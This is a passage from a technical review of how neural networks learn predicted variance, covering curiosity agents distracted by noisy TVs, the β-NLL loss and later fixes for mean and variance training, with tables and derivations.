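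| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| 2 (main experiments) | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |

The TV reduced the distance only in the first two rows, where the ratio is below 1. These are the only settings for which the calculation gives a positive reward for noise after training. The researchers likewise concluded that raising λ or lowering η can make AMA susceptible to the TV.

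Without the TV, Mario is mostly deterministic, so much of the variance that the agent subtracts is probably the model's own reducible error. With η = 2, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the amount subtracted and increased the distance from 616 to 1,092, as expected if subtracting this error had been limiting the agent's progress.

But the second row doesn't fit. With a ratio of 0.5, the agent subtracts less than in the main experiments, yet it travelled only 568. The researchers report no variation between runs for these figures, but the last three rows give a rough idea of it. In those rows, the TV apparently increased the distance by 43 to 99. Pure noise is unlikely to help an agent explore, so differences of this size may well be chance. The increase of 476 is much larger, but it comes from one setting in one game. The main comparison without the TV also suggests that subtracting variance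 does little harm, since plain curiosity about pixels, which subtracts nothing, did only slightly better than AMA.

In MiniGrid, exploration without the TV changed in the opposite direction:

| η | λ | η/λ | States visited without TV | States visited with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 (main experiments) | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
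| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |

The agent visited more states as it subtracted more variance, even without a TV, except that ratios of 5 and 10 gave the same result. If lost curiosity were the main influence, exploration without the TV should have fallen as the ratio rose. These counts can't be compared with the main MiniGrid results because they come from an early version of the code that recorded only one of 16 parallel agents.

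Clipping might explain part of the pattern. When the ratio is 0.1, the agent subtracts very little, and many rewards may reach the upper limit of 1. The agent would then get the same reward for a moderately new place as for a completely new one. Plain curiosity did not have this limit, which could be why it explored well in the main experiments when there was no TV.

The second row is more puzzling. With a ratio of 1, the average reward for a fully learned TV should be zero, but the agent visited only five states when the TV was present. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which they say made the network less likely to predict a high variance, so they lowered λ to 0.1. Clipping could also explain the result, even if the variance output is exactly right.

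Suppose a TV shows a whole number from 0 to 10, each equally likely. The mean is 5 and the variance is 10. If the model has learned both, the unclipped reward with η = λ = 1 averages zero, because the positive and negative rewards cancel. But clipping raises the negative rewards to zero and caps the positive ones at 1. The numbers 0, 1, 9 and 10 have squared errors of 25 or 16, so each earns a reward of 1, while the other seven numbers earn nothing. The average reward is 4/11, or about 0.36, and further training doesn't reduce it.

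With λ = 0.1, the variance output for the same TV is 100. The largest squared error is only 25, so every reward is clipped to zero. An agent that clips its rewards may therefore need to subtract much more than the true noise to stop being rewarded for watching the TV. But subtracting that much also removes the reward for reducible error, unless an individual error is more than ten times the average.

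### A region that is hard but learnable

None of these experiments directly tests whether AMA stops exploring a place that its model could still learn to predict. They either compare noise with easily predicted transitions or measure how far an agent travels in a game where nobody has separated the noise from the model's error.

The closest test is a simulation that Mavor-Parker and colleagues used to plan an experiment on acetylcholine in rodents. A simple agent repeatedly chose which of two regions of a line to sample. The values followed a sine curve in one region and were fresh random numbers in the other. AMA's learned variance fell towards zero in the sine region and stayed high in the random one, while an ensemble's disagreement fell in both.

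The learned variance could therefore separate a learnable region from noise, at least once the network had learned the curve. But a sine curve in one dimension is easy to fit, and the researchers tuned the learning rates by hand. Their agent also chose at random a tenth of the time, so it kept collecting data from both regions whatever reward it received. The simulation therefore does not show what happens when an agent can avoid a region its model has not yet learned.

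Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" that AMA subtracts only the error due to randomness. They also note that the reward keeps changing as the world model trains, which makes learning harder for the agent, though this is true of curiosity methods in general.

They argue that the method works anyway because of other parts of the system. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it can enter a place despite a misleadingly low reward and collect data that might correct the model. In MiniGrid, clipping prevents an overestimated variance from producing a penalty. In the video games, the training algorithm limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update, which may keep an occasional bad reward from having much effect.

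These arguments are convincing for brief or scattered errors but weaker for absorbed error, which can affect every visit to a place for as long as the mean prediction stays wrong. Random actions may bring an agent back to a nearby room, but they are unlikely to take it repeatedly through a long sequence of doors. Even when the agent returns, the data help only if the model learns from them.

One of the researchers' examples shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as noise. They imagine a curious warehouse robot that gets distracted by watching another robot "whose goal it does not understand". The other robot's movements may look random at first, but they could become predictable once the model has learned what that robot is doing. An agent that subtracts learned variance could avoid the distraction, but it could also stop watching before its model learned to predict the movements.

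A direct test could use a maze with three rooms: one already familiar, one with a noisy TV, and one whose outcomes follow a fixed rule that the model learns slowly. The researchers would know the true variance of the noise because they created it. They could compare an agent that subtracts the learned variance with one that subtracts the true variance. If both agents kept visiting the third room until their models had learned the rule, the error absorbed into the learned variance would have done little harm. If only the agent that subtracts the true variance did so, the learned variance would have caused the other agent's loss of curiosity.

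## 2022: why a badly fitted region can stay badly fitted

An agent that subtracts learned variance may stop visiting a place before its world model has learned to predict it. The data already collected there could still correct the model if training uses them well. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training with the Gaussian NLL can fail to do this even when the data are plentiful and the function is simple. Nix and Weigend had warned in 1994 that a network could treat poorly predicted inputs as noisy and then learn little more about them. Seitzer and colleagues followed this process through training and proposed a small change to the loss.

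### A simple curve that the network did not fit

Their main example is the function

y = 0.4 sin(2πx) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The training data were 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 12, so they covered 12 full waves with about 83 points each. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by one output for the mean and one for the variance.

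The network reached the best possible mean in about 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but had not reached it after 10 million with the NLL. Under the NLL, it slowly fitted the waves, starting at the left end of the range, and part of the range was still badly fitted when training stopped. Seitzer and colleagues saw the same behaviour with ten random seeds.

Other optimisers and settings, run for 2 million updates each, also failed to bring the root mean square error below 0.1, although the noise alone would give 0.01. A flat line through the whole curve gives about 0.28. A network that fitted seven eighths of the range perfectly and drew a flat line through the rest would have an error of about 0.1. In a separate search over network sizes and learning rates, larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better, but most settings still fitted the mean poorly. The experiments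 show a very long delay, but they don't rule out that some of these networks would eventually have fitted the curve.

The NLL is much lower with the right mean than with a flat line, but training does not reach that better solution. A flat line at zero has an average squared error of 0.08 from the wave, since the square of a sine averages one half over a full period and 0.4² × ½ = 0.08. Adding the noise variance of 0.0001 gives 0.0801. If the learned variance takes this value, the average loss is −0.76 per point, without the constant. With the right mean and a variance of 0.0001, it is −4.11.

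In the flat region, the learned variance would be 801 times the true noise variance, and nearly all of it would be absorbed error.

### Flat features and cancelling errors

Seitzer and colleagues give two causes. One involves the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes both the mean and the variance. Early in training, these features change almost linearly with x, so the network cannot yet fit the curve's 12 waves. It first learns roughly the best straight line, which is almost flat for this curve, and adjusts the variance to match the remaining error.

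Once a region is badly fitted, the average gradient does little to improve the fit. At the top of a wave, the true mean is 0.4 and the prediction is 0. With a variance of 0.0801, the gradient pushes the prediction up with a strength of 0.4/0.0801, or about 5. At the bottom of the wave, it pushes the prediction down with the same strength. If the features barely differ between the two points, the network can only move both predictions together, so the two pushes cancel.

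Something has to break this symmetry. Small random training batches do so to some extent, because a batch may contain more tops than bottoms. Outliers in the data can have the same effect. Seitzer and colleagues suspected that the features also have to become more curved in the badly fitted region.

To check this, they measured how much the derivatives of the features vary among neighbouring inputs, which is close to zero where the features are nearly linear. This variation was low almost everywhere at first, then rose in the parts of the range that the network later fitted well, and stayed low where the fit remained poor. The result is consistent with their explanation, but the features and the predictions develop together, so the measurement alone can't show which causes the other.

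Flat features alone don't explain the failure either. The same network starts with flat features when it trains with the squared error, but it escapes them, so the difference must come from the loss.

### Most of the weight goes to points that already fit

The other cause is that the gradient for the mean is divided by the predicted variance v. Suppose the network has fitted one part of the curve down to the noise and still predicts a flat line elsewhere. Its learned variances are 0.0001 in the fitted part and 0.0801 in the flat part. Each point is weighted by 1/v, so a point in the fitted part counts 801 times as much as one in the flat part.

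The imbalance grows as the fit improves. When the mean follows a wave to half its height, b² falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and v falls to 0.0201. A point there has four times the weight of a point where the mean is still flat. At nine tenths of the height the factor is 89, and with a perfect fit it is 801. A region that fits slightly better early in training therefore gets a growing share of the later corrections. Seitzer and colleagues call this "rich get richer".

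The larger errors in the flat part partly compensate for the low weight of its points. These errors are typically about 0.28 (√0.0801), compared with 0.01 in the fitted part. But after multiplying error by weight, the gradient of a fitted point is still typically about 28 times as large as that of a point in the flat part. With the squared error, which weights all points equally, this ratio would be reversed. A higher learning rate can't correct the imbalance, because it multiplies all the gradients by the same factor.

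At fitted points, where the predicted mean is correct, the gradients come only from noise and average out to zero. In any one batch, though, they can obscure the weaker gradients from the flat part.

Seitzer and colleagues describe the weighting as biased sampling. For the mean, training with the NLL is equivalent, up to a constant factor in the gradient, to training with the squared error on points drawn with probability proportional to 1/v. With 1,000 points and equal weights, each point has a probability of 0.001 of being drawn. In their run, the probability for points in the badly fitted region fell to about 0.00001.

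A rough calculation gives a similar result. If half of the points are fitted down to the noise and half lie under a flat line, the effective probability of sampling a given point in the flat half is about 0.0000025. The flat half as a whole then supplies one effective sample in every 800. A batch of 100 points contains about 50 from that half, but after weighting they together count as an eighth of a point. The probability in the real run was higher, probably because the fitted part had not reached the noise level everywhere.

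The imbalance grows when the noise in the fitted regions is much smaller than the error in the unfitted ones, and when the fitted points greatly outnumber the others. World models trained in simulators often meet both conditions. In a deterministic simulator the noise is zero, so the weight of an easily predicted transition can keep rising until v reaches the minimum the programmer has set. Seitzer and colleagues set a minimum by adding 0.00000001 to the variance. If a network reached that minimum on easy transitions but still predicted a variance of 0.08 on difficult ones, each easy transition would have about 8 million times the weight of a difficult one.

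The usual training curve may not reveal this. As the weights shift, the network can keep improving its predictions for points whose errors are already tiny, which hardly changes the average error. The curve flattens and training appears finished while the network is still changing. Seitzer and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of errors on a logarithmic scale, where these changes are visible. They add that without a minimum variance the weights may never settle, which can make training unstable.

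### Multiplying the loss by a power of the variance

Seitzer and colleagues proposed weakening the dependence on v instead of removing it completely. Their loss, β-NLL, multiplies the NLL for each data point by v to the power β:

L = sg(v^β) · (½ log v + e²/(2v))

Here sg marks a stop-gradient, which means that training treats v^β as a constant when it computes the gradients. The setting β usually lies between 0 and 1. The two gradients are

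∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/v^(1−β)

∂L/∂v = (v − e²)/(2v^(2−β))

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1, v cancels out of the gradient for the mean, which then equals the gradient of the squared error, but the network still learns a variance.

The stop-gradient is essential because without it, the loss for β = 1 would be ½v log v + e²/2, which puts the error and the variance in separate terms. The best variance would then be about 0.37 (1 divided by the base of the natural logarithm) for every input, regardless of the size of the errors.

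For the sine curve, the effect of β on the balance between a fitted point and a point under the flat line is easy to calculate. The ratio of the weights is 801^(1−β), and the last column also takes the larger errors in the flat part into account:

| β | Weight of a fitted point relative to an unfitted one | Typical gradient of a fitted point relative to an unfitted one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NLL) | 801 | 28 |
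| 0.25 | 151 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.035 |

At β = 0.5, each error is divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the variance output is accurate, the typical gradient is then the same size whether the fit is good or bad. Seitzer and colleagues found that this setting usually gave the best compromise between an accurate mean and a high likelihood, and they recommend it as a starting point. The software library TorchUncertainty includes the loss with 0.5 as its default.

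On the sine curve, β = 0.5 and β = 1 both gave good fits over a wide range of network sizes and learning rates. This is strong evidence that the weighting had prevented the network from learning the curve, because the network, the data and the starting features had not changed.

The value of β-NLL is not a useful measure of progress. With β = 1, its average is about −0.061 for a point under the flat line and −0.0004 for a well-fitted point, so the bad fit appears better. Seitzer and colleagues therefore advise training with β-NLL but monitoring the ordinary NLL.

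β-NLL also can't tell whether a high variance comes from noise or from reducible error. A sensor with a true noise variance of 0.0801 gets the same weight as the badly fitted wave, for every β. Raising β therefore gives more weight to both. When the variance really is noise, this gives up some of the protection that Nix and Weigend, and later Kendall and Gal, valued in the NLL. If the network is also too small to fit everything, β influences where it spends its limited capacity. Seitzer and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the task and on whether the points with high variance are outliers or important cases that are hard to learn.

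Seitzer and colleagues also checked that the new loss still gives sensible variances when the noise does vary. They tested it on the one-dimensional problem from Detlefsen and colleagues' work, in which both the waves and the noise grow with x. Within the training range, networks trained with β above zero learned almost the same variances as those trained with the NLL, and all were close to the truth. Detlefsen and colleagues had reported that an ordinary network badly underestimated the variance on this problem, but Seitzer and colleagues' ordinary network did not.

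One alternative, which Seitzer and colleagues called moment matching, did underestimate the variance. It trains the mean with the squared error and trains the predicted standard deviation to match the absolute error. For a Gaussian, the average absolute error is only about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the predicted variance should be about 0.64 times the true variance even when the mean is perfect. Moment matching was also unstable in several experiments.

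### Predicting how an object moves

The next experiments are closer to a world model because the network had to predict the effect of an action. Seitzer and colleagues used two simulated tasks that also appear in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021), where the first is called 1D-Slide.

In ObjectSlide, an agent and an object can each move left or right along a line. The agent can't cross the middle, so it must hit the object at the right speed to get it to a target on the other side. The network receives the positions and speeds of both, and the agent's action, and predicts how far the object will move in the next step. The dataset contained 180,000 transitions from an agent acting at random, divided equally into training, validation and test data.

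In Fetch-PickAndPlace, a robot arm with seven joints must lift an object and carry it to a target. The network receives 25 numbers describing the arm and object, plus four describing the action, and predicts the object's movement in three dimensions. The dataset for this task had 840,000 transitions from a more capable controller.

For each loss, the researchers tried 96 combinations of learning rate, network size and activation function. They chose the combination with the best likelihood on validation data, retrained it with five random seeds and measured the results on test data. The table gives averages and standard deviations:

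| Loss | ObjectSlide, root mean square error | Fetch, root mean square error | ObjectSlide, log-likelihood | Fetch, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.0192 ± 0.006 | 0.00163 ± 0.00008 | 7.97 ± 3.62 | 18.72 ± 7.32 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.25 | 0.0107 ± 0.004 | 0.00102 ± 0.00004 | 9.03 ± 0.47 | 24.43 ± 1.64 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 ± 0.002 | 0.00096 ± 0.00002 | 9.28 ± 0.75 | 24.68 ± 0.08 |
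| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 ± 0.001 | 0.00102 ± 0.00001 | 6.58 ± 0.29 | 21.32 ± 0.07 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 ± 0.001 | 0.00103 ± 0.00000 | none | none |
| Student-t | 0.0155 ± 0.006 | 0.00117 ± 0.00001 | 11.30 ± 0.03 | 30.44 ± 0.08 |

In ObjectSlide, the NLL-trained network's squared error was about eight times that of a network trained with the squared error, and in Fetch it was about two and a half times as large. Because a similar network avoided this extra error, at least seven eighths of the NLL-trained network's squared error in ObjectSlide and 60% in Fetch was reducible.

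In both tasks, β = 0.5 also gave a higher average likelihood than the NLL, even though the NLL is meant to maximise likelihood. The NLL's likelihoods varied so much between seeds that this difference is uncertain in ObjectSlide. The difference in accuracy is clearer, and it also appeared in the search over 96 combinations of settings. The accuracy of NLL networks depended heavily on the settings, while β-NLL gave good results with most of them. Careful tuning might therefore avoid much of the NLL's problem. Since the researchers chose the settings by likelihood, the table may also understate how accurate the NLL's mean can be when the settings are chosen for accuracy.

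In ObjectSlide, the network trained with the NLL predicted the easy transitions very accurately, but it made large errors and predicted high variance on a long tail of difficult ones. With β-NLL, the network was still very accurate on the easy transitions and did not neglect the difficult ones. Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected transitions were "the most important data points" to predict correctly, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

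In this task, the agent and the object interact by colliding. A network can predict most transitions even if it has learned little about collisions, because the object moves independently of the agent until the two touch. But a planner can't use the model to get the object to the target unless the model predicts what happens in a collision.

Interactions can be rare in robot data. Seitzer and colleagues found in 2021 that an arm moving at random in Fetch-PickAndPlace could influence the object in only 3.3% of transitions. They also noted that physical contacts are hard to model. Weighting by 1/v does the most harm when an event is both rare and hard to model, as contact with an object can be.

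Seitzer and colleagues repeated the sampling analysis for the later Fetch dataset, using 2,000 training points. They compared the NLL's effective sampling probabilities with those expected if each point's variance matched its squared error under a network trained with the squared error. This comparison accounts for some transitions being harder than others. The NLL still gave many points far less weight than expected and effectively never sampled some of them.

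Another relevant result comes from the 2021 work, in which Seitzer and colleagues wanted to detect states where an agent could influence an object. As a simple baseline, they used a network trained with the NLL and averaged the entropy of its predicted Gaussians over many possible actions. Because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, this baseline ranks states by their learned variance. It ranked a state where the agent could influence the object above one where it couldn't 96% of the time in the sliding task and 84% of the time in Fetch.

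Both tasks have deterministic physics, so noise probably doesn't explain the higher variance near the object. More likely, contacts were hard for the network to predict. An agent that treated its learned variance as noise would then treat the places where its actions have an effect as the noisiest. However, the baseline made many false alarms, particularly in the sliding task, so variance was also high in other states.

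### Standard datasets and images

Seitzer and colleagues also compared the losses on 12 standard regression datasets, each divided at random into training and test data 20 times. The table counts the datasets on which each method was statistically indistinguishable from the best one:

| Method | Accuracy of the mean | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12 | none |
| NLL | 5 | 3 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.25 | 6 | 4 |
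| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.75 | 8 | 5 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Student-t | 5 | 10 |
| Stirn and Knowles's mixture prior (VBEM*) | 9 | 8 |

The mean became more accurate as β rose, while the likelihood was best at the middle values. The largest improvement was on a ship engine dataset, where the root mean square error fell from 0.0021 with the NLL to 0.0006 at β = 0.5 and 0.0004 at β = 1. On the building energy data, it fell from 2.25 to 1.12 at β = 0.5. But on a yacht dataset with only 308 examples, the error rose from 1.22 to 2.35.

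β = 1 was often less accurate than the squared error, even though the gradient for the mean output is the same. On the energy data, for example, the errors were 1.54 and 0.92. A likely reason is that the mean and variance outputs share hidden layers, so the variance's gradients also change the features that the mean depends on. The researchers also chose the learning rate by likelihood, which may favour settings that suit the variance. β-NLL removes the direct effect of v on the mean's gradient but leaves these indirect effects in place. Stirn and colleagues later cited the 2022 paper as showing that learning a variance can make the mean less accurate, and looked for a way to prevent it.

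Methods based on the Student-t distribution generally had better likelihoods than β-NLL on these datasets and in the two object tasks. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that this is because such methods account for uncertainty about the variance, so a wrong variance lowers their likelihood less. But the simple Student-t method did not solve the problem with the mean. In ObjectSlide, its likelihood was much higher than that of β-NLL with β = 0.5, yet its error was 0.0155, more than twice as large. A high likelihood is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the difficult transitions.

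The methods with priors on the variance gave mixed results. VBEM, one of Stirn and Knowles's methods, had the most accurate mean in ObjectSlide (error 0.0039) but also the lowest likelihood. The closely related VBEM* had the least accurate mean (error 0.0280). On small datasets such as the yacht dataset, these methods matched β-NLL or did better, probably because the prior reduced overfitting. They are harder to program and need more computation, since each training step has to estimate the prior's penalty from random samples. β-NLL adds one line of code and no noticeable computation.

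In experiments with variational autoencoders, β-NLL with β = 0.5 reduced the root mean square error for images of handwritten digits from 0.237 to 0.151, and the likelihood rose slightly. For images of clothing, the error fell from 0.170 to 0.125, but the likelihood fell too. The gain was much smaller in estimating depth from photographs of indoor scenes, where the error fell from 0.3854 to 0.3789 and the log-likelihood dropped from −4.52 to −7.50. The results for this last test don't include variation between runs, so the small gain in accuracy may be chance. The advantage of β-NLL is clearest for the accuracy of the mean, and clearer in the object tasks than in depth estimation.

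### The variance still contains the error

β-NLL changes how quickly the mean improves, but not what the variance output measures. For a fixed mean prediction, the average gradient for v is

(v − (n + b²))/(2v^(2−β))

The denominator is always positive, so for any β the gradient is zero only when v = n + b², as with the ordinary NLL. The average gradient for the mean is −b/v^(1−β), which is zero only when b is zero, so successful training ends at the same solution with either loss.

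In the half-trained corridor, the best variance is therefore 25 for every β, and it falls to the true noise variance of 9 only when the predicted mean is correct. β-NLL can help the mean become correct sooner if better-fitted places have had most of the weight in training. Until then, the learned variance still includes error from the mean.

The weighting also speeds up corrections to the variance output in badly fitted regions, relative to well-fitted ones. When the mean improves, the variance, which is now too high, can then fall more quickly.

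Whether the mean improves depends on why the fit is bad. If the network is too small, or if regularisation prevents it from following the curve, changing the weights may improve the fit in one region but worsen it in another. The sine curve was a favourable case, since the network could represent the function and had more than enough data.

### From fixed data to an exploring agent

Seitzer and colleagues trained their models on fixed datasets. None of the models decided which data an agent would collect next, and no agent received an intrinsic reward. We can therefore only infer from these experiments how a curious agent would be affected, though the algebra suggests what to expect.

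If an agent's reward is prediction error minus learned variance, low weight and low visit rates could reinforce each other. Suppose a badly predicted room has the variances from the sine example, so each of its transitions has 1/801 of the weight of a transition in a familiar room. If the agent also visits the badly predicted room a tenth as often, the familiar room's total weight in training is 8,010 times as large. With β = 0.5, it would be about 283 times as large. An agent rewarded for the whole prediction error would tend to visit the badly predicted room, but it would have to collect 801 times as much data there as in the familiar room to give the two rooms equal total weight under the NLL.

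Real agents differ from this example in ways that could reduce the problem. They usually keep old transitions and train on them again, so the model can go on learning about a room after the agent has left. New data also keep changing the network's features, which might break the symmetry that kept the fit to the sine curve flat. But old transitions make up a shrinking share of the data as the agent collects more elsewhere.

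The closest example of an exploring agent is in the 2021 study, where Seitzer and colleagues trained a mean and variance network with the NLL on data that the agent was still collecting. They rewarded the agent for reaching states where its choice of action strongly affected the object's predicted movement. With this bonus, the agent reached a 60% success rate at picking up and placing objects in a quarter of the time it took without it. With the bonus as its only reward, it learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object and hold it in the air.

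Absorbed error could weaken this bonus as well. If the model treated contact as noise and predicted the same mean and the same high variance for every action, the bonus would be zero, because the predictions would not depend on the action. The researchers found that their measure missed some states in which the arm was hovering near the object, and they thought a better model might fix this. They had also found that NLL training could be unstable, so they limited how sharply some of the network's layers could respond to their inputs. The NLL did not prevent useful exploration in this case, but the study did not compare it with another loss, and the bonus rewards influence, not prediction error minus a variance.

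The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Probabilistic Neural Networks* project page, which describes the work on β-NLL, mentions "controlled exploration" as one use for noise estimates. β-NLL could help an exploring agent by giving it a better model from the same data. It would not by itself repair the reward used by Mavor-Parker and colleagues' aleatoric mapping agent, because with λ = η = 1 that reward averages zero whenever v has reached n + b², whatever the value of β.

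Whether that matters depends on how much data the agent collected before it left the corridor. If it collected enough to work out the true mean, a model trained with β-NLL might learn the corridor from the stored data, and the agent would lose nothing by staying away. If it left too early, changing β can't make up for the missing observations, and the agent still gets no reward for going back to collect them.

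## 2022 to 2026: changing how mean and variance are trained

β-NLL changes how much weight each data point gets, but the mean and the variance still train together, on the same data and usually through the same hidden layers. Later methods change these arrangements as well. They address three different faults. The mean may be less accurate than the same network could make it. The variance may shrink towards zero because the mean has memorised its training data. Or the variance may contain absorbed error and so overstate the noise. Most of the methods repair one or two of these faults, and almost none repairs the last.

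### Protecting the mean from the variance

Stirn and colleagues started from a simple requirement: adding a variance output to a network should not make its mean less accurate. They call a model "faithful" if its mean is as good as that of the same network trained without the variance output. To get there, they make two changes to the gradients:

- They multiply the mean's gradient by v, which cancels the division by v and leaves the gradient of the squared error. β-NLL does the same when β = 1.
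- They stop the variance's gradient from reaching the layers that the two outputs share.

The loss for one data point is then

L = ½(y − μ)² + ½ log v + (y − sg(μ))²/(2v)

where v is computed from the shared features under a stop-gradient. The proof that this works is short. The shared layers and the mean output receive exactly the gradients they would receive from the squared error alone. If two networks start with the same weights and see the same batches, one with a variance output and one without, their means are identical after every update.

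Stirn and colleagues tested the method on 11 standard regression datasets, with the outcomes scaled to a variance of 1. These are the root mean square errors on three of them:

| Training | Ship engines | Yachts | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no variance output | 0.0247 | 0.0226 | 0.160 |
| NLL | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.193 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.0226 | 0.182 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0226 | 0.168 |
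| Rescaled mean gradient only | 0.207 | 0.135 | 0.195 |
| Protected shared layers only | 0.581 | 0.454 | 0.193 |
| Both changes | 0.0247 | 0.0226 | 0.160 |

Neither change was enough by itself. Rescaling only the mean's gradient still left the error on the ship engines eight times that of the squared-error network, so training the variance output can make the mean's predictions much worse through the layers they share.

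Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also prevents the mean from being better than the squared-error network's. On measurements of how well a gene-silencing system (CRISPR-Cas13) works, β-NLL with β = 0.5 beat the squared-error network, with an error of 0.272 against 0.279.

The method also does little about vanishing variance. On the Boston house prices dataset, the faithful model had an average log-likelihood of −17.4. The same mean predictions with a variance fixed at 1 gave −0.965, so learning the variance made the forecasts far worse. Such a low score suggests that some errors on new data were many times the predicted standard deviation. Stirn and colleagues still list the faithful model as best or tied for best on likelihood for all 11 datasets, but that comparison excludes every model whose mean was significantly less accurate than the baseline's.

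Jordahn and colleagues raise a different objection, that shared layers trained only to predict the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. In their example, the outcome is a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, where ε is random noise. The mean depends only on x₁ and the variance only on x₂, so training for the mean does not require the shared layers to keep information about x₂. Their experiments are consistent with this. When predicting ages from photographs, the faithful model had a worse likelihood than a model with a constant variance.

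The best variance is still n + b², so the faithful method reduces absorbed error only where it makes b smaller.

### Fitting the mean first and regularising the variance more

Sluijterman and colleagues tested Nix and Weigend's advice to fit the mean first, using nearly the same sine curve on which training with the NLL had failed for Seitzer and colleagues. Their network also failed when they trained the mean and variance together from the start, but it learned the curve after a warm-up that trained only the mean. The variance then seemed to overfit slightly. Freezing the mean after the warm-up gave substantially the same results as continuing to train both outputs.

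The warm-up works because holding the variance constant gives all points equal weight. If it ends before the mean is accurate, points with large errors again get too little weight.

Sluijterman and colleagues also proposed regularising the two outputs separately. Regularisation penalises large weights, which generally makes a network's output smoother. The mean and the variance need not be equally smooth. If the noise is constant, for example, the right variance function is flat, however much the mean varies. Nix and Weigend's design gave the two outputs separate hidden units, but many later networks share every layer except the last, which makes it hard to regularise one output more than the other.

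They showed the effect on a quadratic curve with noise that varied along it. They trained four networks without a warm-up, keeping the regularisation of the mean the same and weakening that of the variance each time:

1. With the strongest regularisation, the variance could not follow the changes in the noise.
2. With less, the network learned both functions correctly.
3. With less still, it raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of learning the curve there.
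4. With none, it did not learn the mean at all.

On the sine curve, regularising the variance more than the mean made the warm-up unnecessary. This is likely because a heavily regularised variance function can't rise only over the badly fitted waves, so the loss still gives those waves substantial weight.

Finding the right regularization strengths for the mean and variance takes many training runs. Sluijterman and colleagues considered four values for each, which gives 16 combinations. Testing each combination on ten splits of the data takes 160 runs.

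### Five outcomes from one loss

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens across all combinations of regularisation. They considered networks large enough to fit any training set and minimised

ρ·NLL + (1 − ρ)·[γ·(penalty on the mean) + (1 − γ)·(penalty on the variance)]

Both settings lie between 0 and 1. ρ sets how much the data count relative to the regularisation, and γ sets how much of the regularisation falls on the mean. They found five kinds of result:

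- Both functions are flat, as if the network had not seen the data.
- The mean is flat, and the variance follows the size of the errors around it.
- The mean is smooth and misses many points, and the predicted standard deviation matches each error exactly.
- The mean passes through every point, and the variance vanishes.
- Both functions follow the data without overfitting.

In the second and third cases, the network treats whatever the mean has missed as noise. With weak regularisation, the boundary between this behaviour and vanishing variance is sharp. Wong-Toi and colleagues compare it to a phase transition in physics, where a small change in conditions causes a sudden change in behaviour. Without regularisation the variance vanishes, but even a tiny penalty on the mean can flatten it, because the variance output can account for the resulting error.

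To check that this did not depend on a particular network design, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised how steep the functions were. With r = μ − y for the error on a recorded outcome, the best functions satisfy

r/v = 2γ·((1 − ρ)/ρ)·Δμ/p(x)

r² = v + 4(1 − γ)·((1 − ρ)/ρ)·Δ(1/v)/p(x)

Here p(x) is the density of the data at input x. For a one-dimensional input, Δ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply a function bends.

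If all of the regularisation falls on the mean, γ is 1 and the last equation reduces to v = r². The learned variance then equals the squared error at every point, whether that error is noise or not. Substituting this into the other equation gives

Δμ = (ρ/(2(1 − ρ)))·p(x)/r

The mean therefore bends less where the error is larger, although that is where it most needs to bend. It also bends less where data are sparse, because halving the density has the same effect as doubling the regularisation. An exploring agent that rarely visits a room would learn a smoother, less accurate model of it with the same settings.

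Wong-Toi and colleagues used their map to reduce the search from two regularisation settings to one, and reported better-calibrated models on standard datasets and a large climate dataset. Well-chosen regularisation can prevent both the flat mean and the vanishing variance, but it does not separate reducible error from noise, so whatever the smoothed mean misses is still counted as noise.

Jordahn and colleagues doubt that this approach is right for very large networks. Tuning them often takes too much computation, and they can keep improving on new data after they fit every training point, so regularising the mean to prevent a perfect fit may reduce accuracy.

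### Different outputs for the same Gaussian

A network can also describe the Gaussian by its "natural parameters" instead of its mean and variance:

η₁ = μ/v and η₂ = −1/(2v)

*On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) uses a network with these outputs and passes the second through an exponential to keep the variance positive. *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) combines this choice with a Bayesian method that sets the regularisation strength automatically. This avoids the search that separate regularisation otherwise requires.

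The attraction is in the gradients. Differentiating the NLL with respect to the new outputs gives

∂L/∂η₁ = μ − y

∂L/∂η₂ = μ² + v − y²

Neither gradient is divided by v, so a high variance no longer weakens the learning signal directly. But the mean now depends on both outputs, since μ = η₁v. Suppose the model correctly predicts a mean of 20 in the corridor but its variance is still 25, so η₁ is 0.8. If the variance falls to 9 and η₁ stays the same, the predicted mean drops to 7.2. To keep the mean at 20, η₁ has to rise to 2.22 as the variance falls.

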